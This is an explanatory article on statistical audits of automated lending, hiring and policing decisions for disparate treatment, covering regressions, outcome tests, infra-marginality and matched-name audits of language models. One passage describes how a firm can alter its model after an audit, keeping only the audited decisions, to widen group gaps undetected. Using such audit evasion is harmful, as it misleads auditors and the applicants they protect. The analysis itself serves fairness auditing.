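# Auditing automated decision systems for disparate treatment with outcome tests, utility controls and sensitivity bounds

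## What the auditor is asked to show

Auditing an automated decision system for disparate treatment means finding out whether it treats some people differently because of a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts decisions. An automated decision system is software that makes, or effectively settles, decisions about people. Such software helps decide who gets a loan, which defendants go home before trial and whose tax return an agency examines, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a cutoff. Auditors seldom have direct evidence of why developers built a system as they did, so they run statistical tests on records of who applied, what the system decided and, for some of the people, how things turned out. These tests come mostly from research on human decision makers such as loan officers, employers and the police.

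Suppose a lender's software approves 70% of applicants from one group and 55% from another. The gap alone does little to show why the rates differ. The second group may have lower incomes and shorter credit histories, which the software weighs the same way for everyone. Or the software may use group membership as an input. Someone at the lender may have added a variable because it would screen out the second group, or may have set a higher cutoff for that group. American law and economics classify these possibilities differently, so a finding under one scheme does not translate directly into the other.

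### Treatment and impact in law

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It can be open, as when a lender relaxes its credit standards for a white applicant but not for a minority applicant in a similar position. It can also work through a proxy, a neutral-looking variable that someone chose for its effect on the group. In redlining, the standard example, lenders used address-based rules to refuse mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. As Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, an analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the lender discriminates through the neighbourhood.

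Disparate impact means an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. An employer causes it by requiring a high-school diploma for work that does not need one, when Black employees are less likely than white employees to have a diploma. These are roughly the facts of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case behind the doctrine. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) contrasts the diploma requirement with a technology company's requirement that its software engineers have a computer science degree. The degree requirement also excludes Black applicants disproportionately, but the effect is justified because the degree teaches skills the job uses. Even a justified policy can fail the legal test if a workable alternative would serve the same goal with less adverse effect.

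Intent is harder to define than these definitions suggest. Grossman and colleagues call it the crucial element of disparate treatment. Yet the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules against credit discrimination, treats disparate treatment as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". These positions conflict less if intent means basing the decision on the group rather than wishing the group harm. A lender that feeds applicants' sex into a model to predict repayment better has that kind of intent, even if its aims are benign. The conflict remains when the unequal treatment is unconscious. A loan officer who asks minority applicants for extra paperwork without noticing it has broken the credit rules, but it is much less clear whether a government official who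 did the same would have the "discriminatory purpose" that the Constitution forbids.

The part of the definition that covers proxies is also awkward to apply to software. When a lender trains a model on several hundred variables, the fitting procedure, rather than a person, gives weight to whatever predicts repayment. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that in a rich enough dataset, the other variables can reconstruct the protected attribute. Because the fitting procedure has no purposes, whether weight on a proxy amounts to disparate treatment depends on who supplied the variable, who saw its effect on approvals and kept it anyway, and why they did so.

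The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact now matters more in credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) takes the position that the federal credit statute does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Two organisations have sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), neutral criteria that a creditor adopts as proxies still count as disparate treatment under the new rule.

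### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists start from the decision maker's objective. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, a taste-based discriminator sacrifices some of that objective to disfavour a group, as when an employer passes over profitable workers or a lender turns away good borrowers. In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described statistical discriminators, who want only to predict well and use group membership because it improves their predictions. It does so if the outcome differs on average between the groups and the other available information predicts the outcome imperfectly, which is nearly always the case.

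A hypothetical lender makes loans of $1,000, earns $150 on each one that is repaid and loses $850 on each default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 85%, since 0.85 × $150 equals 0.15 × $850. The lender knows only each applicant's group and income band, and each band has equal numbers of applicants from both groups.

| Income band | Chance of repayment, group 0 | Chance of repayment, group 1 | Both groups together |
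|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| Second | 88% | 82% | 85% |
| Third | 94% | 88% | 91% |
| Top | 98% | 92% | 95% |

A lender that ignores group membership and approves everyone in a band with at least an 85% repayment rate lends to the top three bands of both groups. A statistical discriminator looks at the group columns and refuses group 1 applicants in the second band, because those loans lose $30 on average. It makes more money than the lender that ignores group membership. A taste-based discriminator uses the same columns but requires a 90% chance of repayment from group 1, so it also refuses that group's third band, where each loan would have earned $30 on average.

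In practice the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships, and in the results they published in 1995, Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The dealers may have been prejudiced, or they may have guessed, rightly or wrongly, that Black customers had fewer competing offers, and priced accordingly. *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts the study and reports tentative evidence for the second explanation. Mistaken beliefs make the distinction even harder to draw. If the lender in the example believed that group 1's third band repaid at 82% when the true figure was 88%, it would lose the same $30 per applicant as the taste-based lender, even though it had no distaste for anybody.

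The chapter puts little weight on the distinction for automated systems because it holds that software will not produce taste-based discrimination unless someone explicitly programs the prejudice in. This argument is reasonable for a model that predicts repayment. It is weaker for a model trained to copy loan officers' past approvals, since that model would also learn any stricter standard the officers had applied to a particular group. A lender can also leave the model unchanged and introduce prejudice through the cutoff.

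### Where the two schemes disagree

Legally, disparate treatment includes both taste-based and statistical discrimination. Grossman and colleagues describe it as covering decisions that intentionally condition on the group, whether to harm it or to achieve some other goal. Under the CFPB commentary, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as a predictor, provided that it does not count an older applicant's age against them. It may not use any other prohibited trait as a variable, however well that trait predicts.

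The statistical discriminator in the example sacrifices no profit, predicts accurately, and holds every applicant to the same 85% standard. An auditor looking for sacrificed profit would therefore clear it, even though it breaks the law on every application it scores if group membership means race or sex.

According to the same commentary, scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, and the danger comes from the discretion that staff exercise alongside the score. That holds for a system whose builders excluded the protected traits and chose the remaining variables for honest reasons, so the auditor also has to establish whether they did.

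### Notation and two basic tests

The tests need a few symbols. C is the applicant's group, with C = 1 for the group whose treatment is in doubt and C = 0 for the comparison group. X stands for all the information available about the applicant at the time of the decision, including C where it is known; a given system may use only part of it. A is the decision, with A = 1 for approval. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for repayment, and a lender observes Y only for loans it has made. Risk is the probability of the outcome given the information:

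R = Pr(Y = 1 | X)

The word can be confusing at first, because in lending a high R helps the applicant. When police decide whom to search, R is the probability that a search finds a weapon, and a high R makes the search more likely. In both settings, R is a proxy for how useful the decision would be to the person making it.

A decision maker who follows a cutoff rule approves an applicant (A = 1) when R is at least t, where t may depend on the group. If t₁ differs from t₀, the groups face a double standard. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, follow Becker in defining discrimination as this double standard. If t₁ > t₀, for example, members of group 1 get loans only if they are exceptionally good risks. (They write G for the group and D for the decision; Jung and colleagues use C and A.) The definition does not depend on motive or on whether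 C was among the system's inputs.

A benchmark test compares two groups' decision rates, Pr(A = 1 | C = 0) and Pr(A = 1 | C = 1), often after adjusting for variables such as credit score, income and savings. A gap that remains after adjustment suggests discrimination, unless the analyst has left out a legitimate factor that differs between the groups.

An outcome test compares two groups' success rates among people who received the decision, Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1, C = 0) and Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1, C = 1). If group 1's borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held that group to a higher cutoff. But average repayment rates can also differ this way when both groups face the same cutoff, a problem known as infra-marginality.

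### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can put three questions to a system like the lender's, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. *Does the system use the attribute?* This is a question about inputs: whether C, or a variable standing in for C, changes the decision when everything else stays the same.
2. *Does it apply a double standard?* This is a question about cutoffs on the true R, and answering it takes data on outcomes.
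3. *Did someone intend the result?* This is a question about people. Decision records bear on it only indirectly, and Jung and colleagues observe that a constitutional claim typically needs documents as well, such as an acknowledgement of an illegitimate motive.

The answers can come apart, as they do for the three lenders in the example and for a fourth that practises redlining.

| Lender | Uses the attribute? | Double standard on true R? | Intended? |
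|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from income and group, one 85% cutoff | Yes | No | Use of the group, yes; harm to it, no |
| Same predictions, but demands 90% from group 1 | Yes | Yes, against group 1 | Yes |
| Refuses a whole neighbourhood in order to exclude group 1 | Through a proxy | Yes, in effect, against the good risks who live there | Yes |
| Predicts from income alone, one 85% cutoff | No | Yes, in favour of group 1 | No |

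The lender in the last row never looks at the group, yet it approves group 1 applicants in the second income band and refuses group 0 applicants in the lowest band, even though both have an 82% chance of repaying. Ignoring group membership can hurt a disadvantaged group as easily as help it. Jung and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that leaves out sex overstates the risk that women will reoffend, and a single cutoff on that score detains women at a lower true risk than men. Adding sex to the model would remove this double standard, but a lender with the same problem could not add the group attribute to its model without breaking the credit rules.

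So the presence or absence of a double standard does not establish whether a system uses the attribute. This matters for the newer method of comparing people at equal R. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, the later version of the paper by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, ties that method to one element of the disparate-impact test, whether an adverse effect has a legitimate justification. It does not present the method as a test of disparate treatment. An auditor who wants to use it as one has to connect the difference in standards to a decision that somebody made because of the group.

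## Testing whether the system uses the protected attribute

If a lender gives an auditor access to its software, the auditor can check whether the protected attribute C is among the variables the model takes in, and can run an applicant's file, change one field and run it again. This is close to sending the same applicant back with a different race, which an auditor can't do when testing a human loan officer. These checks involve more reading and rerunning than statistics. Auditors who have only records of past decisions must use regression instead.

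### Reading the input list

If the list of model inputs contains race or sex, the auditor only has to confirm that the deployed model gives that field some weight. The absence of such a field is less conclusive, because other fields can act as proxies for it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a toy example of a bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status but notices that a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts each explain half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the other two variables lose their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

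An auditor with repayment records can run the same check on any suspicious input by fitting a model of repayment with and without C and seeing how far the input's coefficient falls. With real inputs, the coefficient seldom falls to zero. A postcode, for instance, may carry information about both local house prices and race. Fagan proposes that in such cases a lender should remove a proxy if the model predicts just as well without it. This rule is easy to apply when accuracy does not change, but it requires judgment when accuracy falls slightly. It also does not distinguish between a bank that chose the surname variable to exclude divorced applicants and one whose software selected it from several hundred candidate variables.

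### Changing one field

Where C is an input, the auditor can measure its effect on any file directly. If l stands for the values of all the other inputs, the effect is

D(l) = A(l, C = 1) − A(l, C = 0)

If a system always returns the same answer to the same file, a single case in which D(l) differs from zero proves that C affected the decision. Failing to find one proves little unless the auditor chose the files well. The lender in the earlier example, which predicts repayment from income and group and uses 85% as its cutoff for lending, refuses everyone in the lowest income band and approves everyone in the top two. Changing the group therefore alters its decision only in the second-lowest band, and an auditor who made up only well-paid test applicants would find no difference.

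Comparing scores avoids this problem, because the predicted chance of repayment drops by six points in every band when the group changes. If the lender releases only decisions, the test files should be close to the cutoff. Neither version of the test shows the lender's reasons. The lender that demands 90% from group 1 also fails the test in the second and third bands.

*Testing discrimination in practice* calls experiments of this kind tests of blindness, meaning that they test whether a decision maker directly uses the attribute. They hold constant everything that usually goes with the attribute, such as neighbourhood or school, so they probably understate how much irrelevant characteristics affect real applicants. That is acceptable if the charge is open use of C, but a test that leaves the neighbourhood unchanged will miss a neighbourhood variable that someone picked as a proxy.

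### Matched applications for language models

Many newer screening systems use a language model to read résumés or loan files as text, so auditors have no race field to change. The text can still indicate race through names, schools, clubs and ways of writing. Auditors have therefore borrowed a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In the best-known experiment, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

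Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this experiment on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, with a distinctively white name on one and a distinctively Black name on the other. Each model had to answer yes or no to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, which gives a gap of

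(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired data, uses only the pairs with different answers. If race made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly. They split 953 to 443, which gives a test statistic of (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

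Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Favouring Black applicants is also disparate treatment because, as Gao and colleagues say, a screener that favours either group fails to treat people equally.

Different answers within a pair may not be due to race. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but its net gap was only 3 points because most of the differences cancelled out between the groups. The model may have been responding to particular names, or its answers to borderline files may be unstable. To separate these effects from the effect of race, an auditor can test pairs with two names from the same group and run identical files twice.

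In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a white-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within 22 pairs. It approved only the application with the white-associated name in 12 of them, and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10.

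The model still represented the difference internally. Tripathy and Buckmann computed the average difference between its internal activations for the two versions of each application. They then magnified that difference up to 40 times and added it to the middle layers while the model processed white-named applications it had approved. Almost all the approvals turned into refusals. Differences computed from two sets of names of the same race had much less effect. They conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. But the 1,500 ordinary pairs are better evidence of whether this model used race under this prompt, because no real application contains a magnified signal. The experiment is still a reason to repeat the audit whenever the lender changes the prompt or retrains the model.

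The amount of detail in the file also affects the result. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), five language models set mortgage rates for applicants whose race the prompt stated outright. The racial differences generally shrank when the prompt included more about the loan and the borrower. Even with the fuller prompt, four of the five models showed larger differences than an earlier study had found in human lending with similar controls. Test files should therefore contain as much information as real ones, or the audit will exaggerate the effect of race on real applicants.

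An approval test can also miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that prepare mortgage files, changes the name on an incoming bank transfer and records whether the model marks the money as coming from abroad. Seven models did so for 15.7% of transfers from people with English names, and far more often for names from other languages. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin script reduced the bias to roughly the level for Spanish and French names. The models were using names as evidence of where money came from, which is statistical discrimination.

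All these audits depend on the cue used to represent the group. A name may suggest class as well as race, and a model may respond differently to a name than to dialect or an explicit statement of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. The same paper cites evidence that models can infer applicants' identity from the prose of résumés even after identifying details are removed, so deleting the name does not guarantee that a model can't identify the applicant's group.

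In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how much a model's treatment of racial groups depends on the form of the question. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. They tried to reproduce this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 prompts to five models. They put 40 names on each of 12 base profiles per field and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. To keep the rankings from looking like a test, they mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

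The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. That test could reliably detect gaps of about half a percentage point, so it would have caught most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in other, mostly older models, though not the smallest ones.

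Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same measure was 0.049. The two estimates are too imprecise to establish that position matters more, but an auditor who always listed the white-named candidate first could easily have mistaken the effect of position for an effect of the name. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. Changing the wording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 standard deviations, until they noticed that the Black names in that part of the study happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01.

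Showing a model four identical applications under four names was uninformative. The models judged them equal every time, but they also judged applications equal when they differed only in a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of these undisguised comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. The paper recommends using several question formats, checking that the groups had equally good applications, and planting a known disparity in the data to confirm that the audit can find it. The planted disparity matters most when the audit finds no other disparity, because an audit that can't detect a gap of known size can't show that a system treats groups equally.

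### When the firm changes the model afterwards

A firm that knows which files the auditor tested can keep its answers to those files and change the rest. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, work out how much room this leaves. In their setup an auditor checks the model's decisions on at most B people, and the firm then deploys a different model that agrees with the first one on those people only. The measure of unfairness is the gap between the groups' approval rates. To widen a gap in favour of group 0, the firm would approve group 0 applicants it had refused and refuse group 1 applicants it had approved. If N is the number of people in those two sets and s_max is the size of the larger group, the firm can always widen the gap by at least

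(N − B) / s_max

whenever N exceeds B.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the audited model approves 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Then N = 400 + 500 = 900, counting the rejected applicants in group 0 and the approved applicants in group 1. If the auditor checks 300 people, all from those 900, the firm can still widen the gap by (900 − 300)/1,000, or 60 points, from 10 points to 70. If the auditor chooses the 300 at random, the firm can widen the gap further, because some of the checks fall on people whose decisions it didn't want to change.

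The bound describes a worst case in which the firm's model can memorise any pattern of decisions. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found less manipulation than the theory allows, and larger audits reduced it but did not eliminate it. The result also assumes that the auditor never sees the deployed model. An auditor who can compare the tested version with the one in use, or rerun a random sample of real decisions, can rule out much of this manipulation. Records of real decisions are therefore valuable even to someone who has already run the tests above.

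### The all-covariate regression

The standard way to analyse such records is to regress the decision on group membership and everything else in the file, an all-covariate or kitchen-sink regression. With L₁ to Lₖ as the recorded variables other than C, its linear form is

Pr(A = 1 | C, L) = α + βC + γ₁L₁ + … + γₖLₖ

The coefficient β is the gap in approval rates between members of the two groups who match on every recorded variable. Jung and colleagues call estimating β the most common statistical test for intentional discrimination. Analysts control for every factor that might have affected the decision, except obvious proxies for the attribute, and treat a nonzero β as a sign that the attribute influenced the decision maker.

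Applied to fully automated decisions, the test has little to discover. Suppose the system computes A = f(L) from logged inputs that do not include C. Then

Pr(A = 1 | L, C) = f(L)

and C does not appear on the right-hand side. People with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their group, so a regression that contains f(L) in the correct form has β = 0. The auditor has estimated from thousands of records what a look at the code would have shown.

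In practice β often differs from zero anyway, because the auditor has the wrong form for f. Suppose a lender approves everyone above the lowest of four income bands and never looks at the group. Group 0 has 100 applicants, with 10, 10, 10 and 70 in the four bands from lowest to highest. Group 1 also has 100, with 40, 40, 10 and 10. An auditor who enters income as a number from 1 to 4 fits a straight line to a rule that has a single step. The regression then gives β = 0.17, as if the lender favoured group 1 by 17 percentage points. Entering each band as its own variable brings β to exactly zero. Other income distributions can make the false effect negative.

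A missing input causes the better-known error, omitted-variable bias. If the system uses a variable Z that the auditor does not have, the estimated coefficient on C tends towards

β + γδ

where γ is the effect of Z on the decision and δ is the difference in Z between otherwise similar members of the two groups. Suppose a clean payment record raises the chance of approval by 20 points, and group 1 applicants have one 30 points less often than comparable group 0 applicants. An auditor without payment records will find a gap of 0.20 × (−0.30), or −6 points, in a system that never considers the group.

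The regression can also miss a system's use of C. When the controls are detailed enough to reconstruct C, the regression can barely separate C's effect from theirs, so β can be small and uncertain even if the system uses C openly. *Testing discrimination in practice* calls the method brittle for this reason and notes that it can lead to competing expert reports, as in the lawsuit over race in Harvard's admissions.

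The regression is more useful where people can alter the software's output. *The Rise and (Potential) Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation* (2017) describes a lawsuit against Wells Fargo, which set core mortgage prices by algorithm and let its staff and outside brokers add markups at their discretion. The plaintiffs' expert, Howell Jackson, analysed about 5.65 million loans. The table shows how much higher the annual percentage rate was for minority borrowers than for white borrowers, in hundredths of a percentage point.

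| Variables held constant | Black borrowers | Hispanic borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 24.5 |
| Month of the rate lock | 62.5 | 24.7 |
| Month and credit score | 26.2 | 13.4 |
| Month, credit score and the other underwriting variables | 10.1 | 6.4 |

If the algorithm alone had set prices from these variables, the estimate in the last row would be zero. The remaining difference is what one would expect if salespeople marked up minority borrowers' loans more, though unrecorded differences between borrowers could also contribute to it. The estimate also controls for the type of loan, the documentation and the length of any prepayment penalty, so if salespeople steered minority borrowers into more expensive kinds of loan, it would leave out the cost of that steering.

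### The diploma in Griggs

The Wells Fargo problem is an instance of included-variable bias. It comes from holding constant a factor that carries a disparity without justifying it, and the diploma requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* is the classic case. Jung and colleagues reduce the case to a small model. Let H = 1 for employees with a high-school diploma, and let E be experience, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here C = 1 stands for Black employees and C = 0 for white employees. Half the employees belong to each group, half have diplomas, and the correlation between C and H is ρ. Experience does not depend on race or on having a diploma. The company promotes people with probability

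Pr(A = 1 | E, H) = E · H

so nobody without a diploma gets promoted, and among those with one the chance rises with experience.

Compare first a Black and a white employee with the same experience and the same diploma status. Their chances are both E · H, so the gap is zero. Now compare employees with the same experience and leave the diploma out. The share of each group with a diploma follows from the correlation:

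Pr(H = 1 | C = 1) = (1 + ρ)/2 and Pr(H = 1 | C = 0) = (1 − ρ)/2

Multiplying each share by E gives the chance of promotion, and subtracting the second from the first leaves E · ρ. Average experience is one half, so the average gap is ρ/2.

If ρ = −0.4, then 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas. The table shows a workforce of 1,000.

| | White employees | Promoted | Black employees | Promoted |
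|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diploma | 350 | 175 (50%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| Without diploma | 150 | 0 | 350 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 175 (35%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

Among employees with the same diploma status, the company promotes the two groups at the same rate, but overall it promotes white employees more than twice as often. Two technically correct regressions on the same data show the same pattern. The coefficient on race tends to zero as the sample grows if the regression controls for experience, the diploma and their product, but to −0.2 if it controls only for experience.

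Ian Ayres, the economist and lawyer who ran the car-dealership study, named the problem and has argued for years that analysts overlook it. He made the argument to the Supreme Court in a housing case, in *Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Ayres, 2014), using 1,000 invented job applicants. The employer hires only people who are qualified and hold a diploma, though the diploma is irrelevant to the job. With controls for qualification and diploma, the coefficient for Black applicants is 0.004, effectively zero. Without the diploma control, it is −0.106, so equally qualified Black applicants are about 11 percentage points less likely to get an offer. Ayres treats the change in the coefficient as evidence for the plaintiff because it shows how much of the shortfall the diploma rule accounts for.

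The right regression depends on the charge. To test whether the employer used race, the analyst should control for every other factor the employer used, justified or not, because each is an alternative explanation for the decision. To measure unjustified disparity, the analyst has to leave out the unjustified factors, because controlling for them removes the effect in dispute. A regression that controls for everything therefore suits a test of whether the employer used race but gives a biased estimate of unjustified disparity. A company that reports a race coefficient of zero after controlling for all its inputs may be right that it didn't use race, but it hasn't shown that its decisions are free of unjustified disparity.

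### Redlining

Redlining complicates this division because controlling for neighbourhood hides disparate treatment as well. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one neighbourhood in order to keep out group 1, and approves 80% of applicants from everywhere else. If 60% of group 1 applicants and 10% of group 0 applicants live in that neighbourhood, the lender approves 32% of group 1 and 72% of group 0. This 40-point gap disappears when the audit controls for neighbourhood, and changing only the applicant's race in the file would not alter any decision.

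Leaving out the neighbourhood restores the gap, but a gap would also appear for a lender that avoided the area for a sound reason, such as regular flooding. Decision records look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out whether the neighbourhood predicts losses and, separately, who chose the variable and why.

Even in *Griggs*, the company's intent is open to dispute. Jung and colleagues note that the Court found no evidence that the company had adopted the diploma requirement for a discriminatory purpose, while Ayres considers the requirement a likely pretext for intentional discrimination. The regression that includes the diploma gives a race coefficient of zero whichever view is right.

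### Capping the coefficients

Most variables in a credit file are harder to classify than the diploma because they help predict both repayment and race. Including them in full hides part of the disparity, while dropping them means blaming the lender for real differences in risk. Ayres proposes including such a variable but capping its coefficient at a level the business can justify.

In *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, Hutchins reports an example from car finance. Loans made without full documentation of the borrower's finances may cost a lender more, and minority borrowers may take them more often. Ayres suggested asking financial experts what the extra cost is and treating a charge of that size as justified. In the data he discussed, the added charge for such loans was more than three times a reasonable estimate of the cost.

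Capping the extra interest attributed to a control can leave more of a racial gap unexplained. Suppose minority borrowers pay 0.40 percentage points more interest on average, and 40% of them take undocumented loans, compared with 20% of white borrowers. If the estimated extra interest on these loans is 1.5 points in an ordinary regression, the control explains 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 of the gap and leaves 0.10. If experts put the justified extra cost at 0.5 points, the capped control explains only 0.10 and leaves 0.30. To impose the cap, the analyst subtracts 0.5 points from the rate on each undocumented loan and then regresses the adjusted rates on race.

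The remaining gap depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 0.5 points, the gap is three times as large as in the ordinary regression. With a cap of 1.0, which a lender's expert might argue for, it falls to 0.20. Jung and colleagues object that specific limits are difficult to determine and defend, and a model with several hundred inputs could need several hundred of them. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, counts variables only to the extent that they help predict the outcome, so the analyst needs to know how the loans turned out as well as who received them.

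## Comparing success rates: the outcome test

A regression of approvals gives misleading results when the lender knew relevant facts about applicants that the auditor doesn't. Repayment records reduce this problem because whatever the lender knew about applicants' reliability is reflected, on average, in how often they repay. Becker's outcome test relies on this, and the versions now used to audit software start from the same argument.

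### Becker's argument

With $150 to gain and $850 to lose, the hypothetical lender expects to make this many dollars on an applicant whose chance of repaying is R:

150R − 850(1 − R) = 1,000R − 850

Becker's reasoning, applied to this lender, has four steps.

1. A lender that wants only profit approves everyone on whom it expects to make money. Its marginal applicant, the weakest one it is still willing to approve, has an R of 85% and earns it nothing on average.
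2. Group membership does not appear in the formula. The marginal applicant therefore has the same R in both groups, however much the groups differ in income or credit history.
3. A lender that demands 90% from group 1 expects to make $50 on its marginal applicant from that group and nothing on its marginal applicant from group 0. It could make more money by approving more of group 1, so it is in effect paying to turn them away.
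4. If marginal borrowers from group 1 repay more often than marginal borrowers from group 0, the lender has held group 1 to a higher standard.

The statistical discriminator, with its single 85% cutoff, passes this test. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) concludes that outcome tests miss an important source of discrimination and can't rule out every violation of American anti-discrimination law.

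### Why average success rates mislead

Loan records seldom show which borrowers were marginal, so the usual test compares the groups' average repayment rates among everyone the lender approved. Jung and colleagues give an example of how this fails. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank can tell the types apart and approves anyone with at least a 90% chance, whatever their race. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. An auditor comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that the bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard. The averages differ because the good risks in one group are even better than the good risks in the other, a problem known as infra-marginality.

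The same problem can hide a real double standard. The table uses the repayment rates of the four income bands from the earlier lending example and assumes the bands are equal in size.

| Lender | Average repayment, group 0 | Average repayment, group 1 | Lowest approved band, group 0 | Lowest approved band, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% cutoff for everyone | 93.3% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| 85% for group 0, 90% for group 1 | 93.3% | 92% | 88% | 92% |

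Group 1's borrowers repay less often on average at both lenders, so an auditor who looked only at averages would clear the second lender, or even accuse it of favouring group 1. Comparing the lowest approved bands gives the right answer in both rows.

In *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can mislead auditors in practice too. To address this, their threshold test and Gaebler and Goel's later robust test compare decision rates as well as success rates.

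### Drivers who respond to searches

Average and marginal success rates are equal if everyone the decision maker selects has the same risk. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, argued that this happens when police search cars for drugs, because drivers react to the chance of a search.

In their model, a driver gains u from carrying drugs undetected and loses j if police search the car. If police search a fraction g of such drivers, carrying drugs is worth (1 − g)u − gj on average, which is zero when

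g = u / (u + j)

If police searched less often than this, everyone of that type would carry drugs, and police would have good reason to search them all. If they searched more often, nobody would carry drugs and searching would be pointless. In equilibrium, drivers are indifferent between carrying and not carrying, and police are indifferent between searching and not searching. Police are indifferent when the share of drivers carrying drugs equals the cost of a search, expressed as a fraction of the value of a successful find. An officer without prejudice has the same search cost for every race, so the hit rate (the share of searches that find drugs) should be the same for every race.

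Search rates can still differ widely. Suppose carrying drugs undetected is worth 1 unit to everyone, but a guilty driver who is searched loses 9 units in group 0 and 3 in group 1. Unprejudiced police would search 10% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 and find drugs equally often in both. A prejudiced officer who gets some satisfaction from searching group 1 would keep searching its members even if the hit rate was lower. So in police searches, unlike in lending, a lower success rate suggests bias against the group.

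Knowles and colleagues tested this on 1,590 searches that Maryland police made on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. The state had agreed to keep the records when it settled a racial-profiling lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches but only about 18% of motorists, according to an ACLU study. Knowles and colleagues report that police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. Chance alone would produce a Black–white difference at least that large about one time in three. They concluded that the searches were consistent with police trying to find as many drugs as possible, without prejudice against Black drivers. The lower rate for Hispanic drivers suggested prejudice against them, though it came from only 97 searches.

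ACLU lawyers had argued that nearly equal hit rates, 28.4% for Black drivers and 28.8% for white drivers, showed that searching so many Black drivers was unnecessary for finding drugs. Knowles and colleagues call this use of the figures ironic, because in their model unprejudiced policing produces equal hit rates. But the model also allows unprejudiced officers to use race to decide whom to search, which is disparate treatment. As a result, innocent drivers of one race face more searches, which Knowles and colleagues acknowledge may be unfair.

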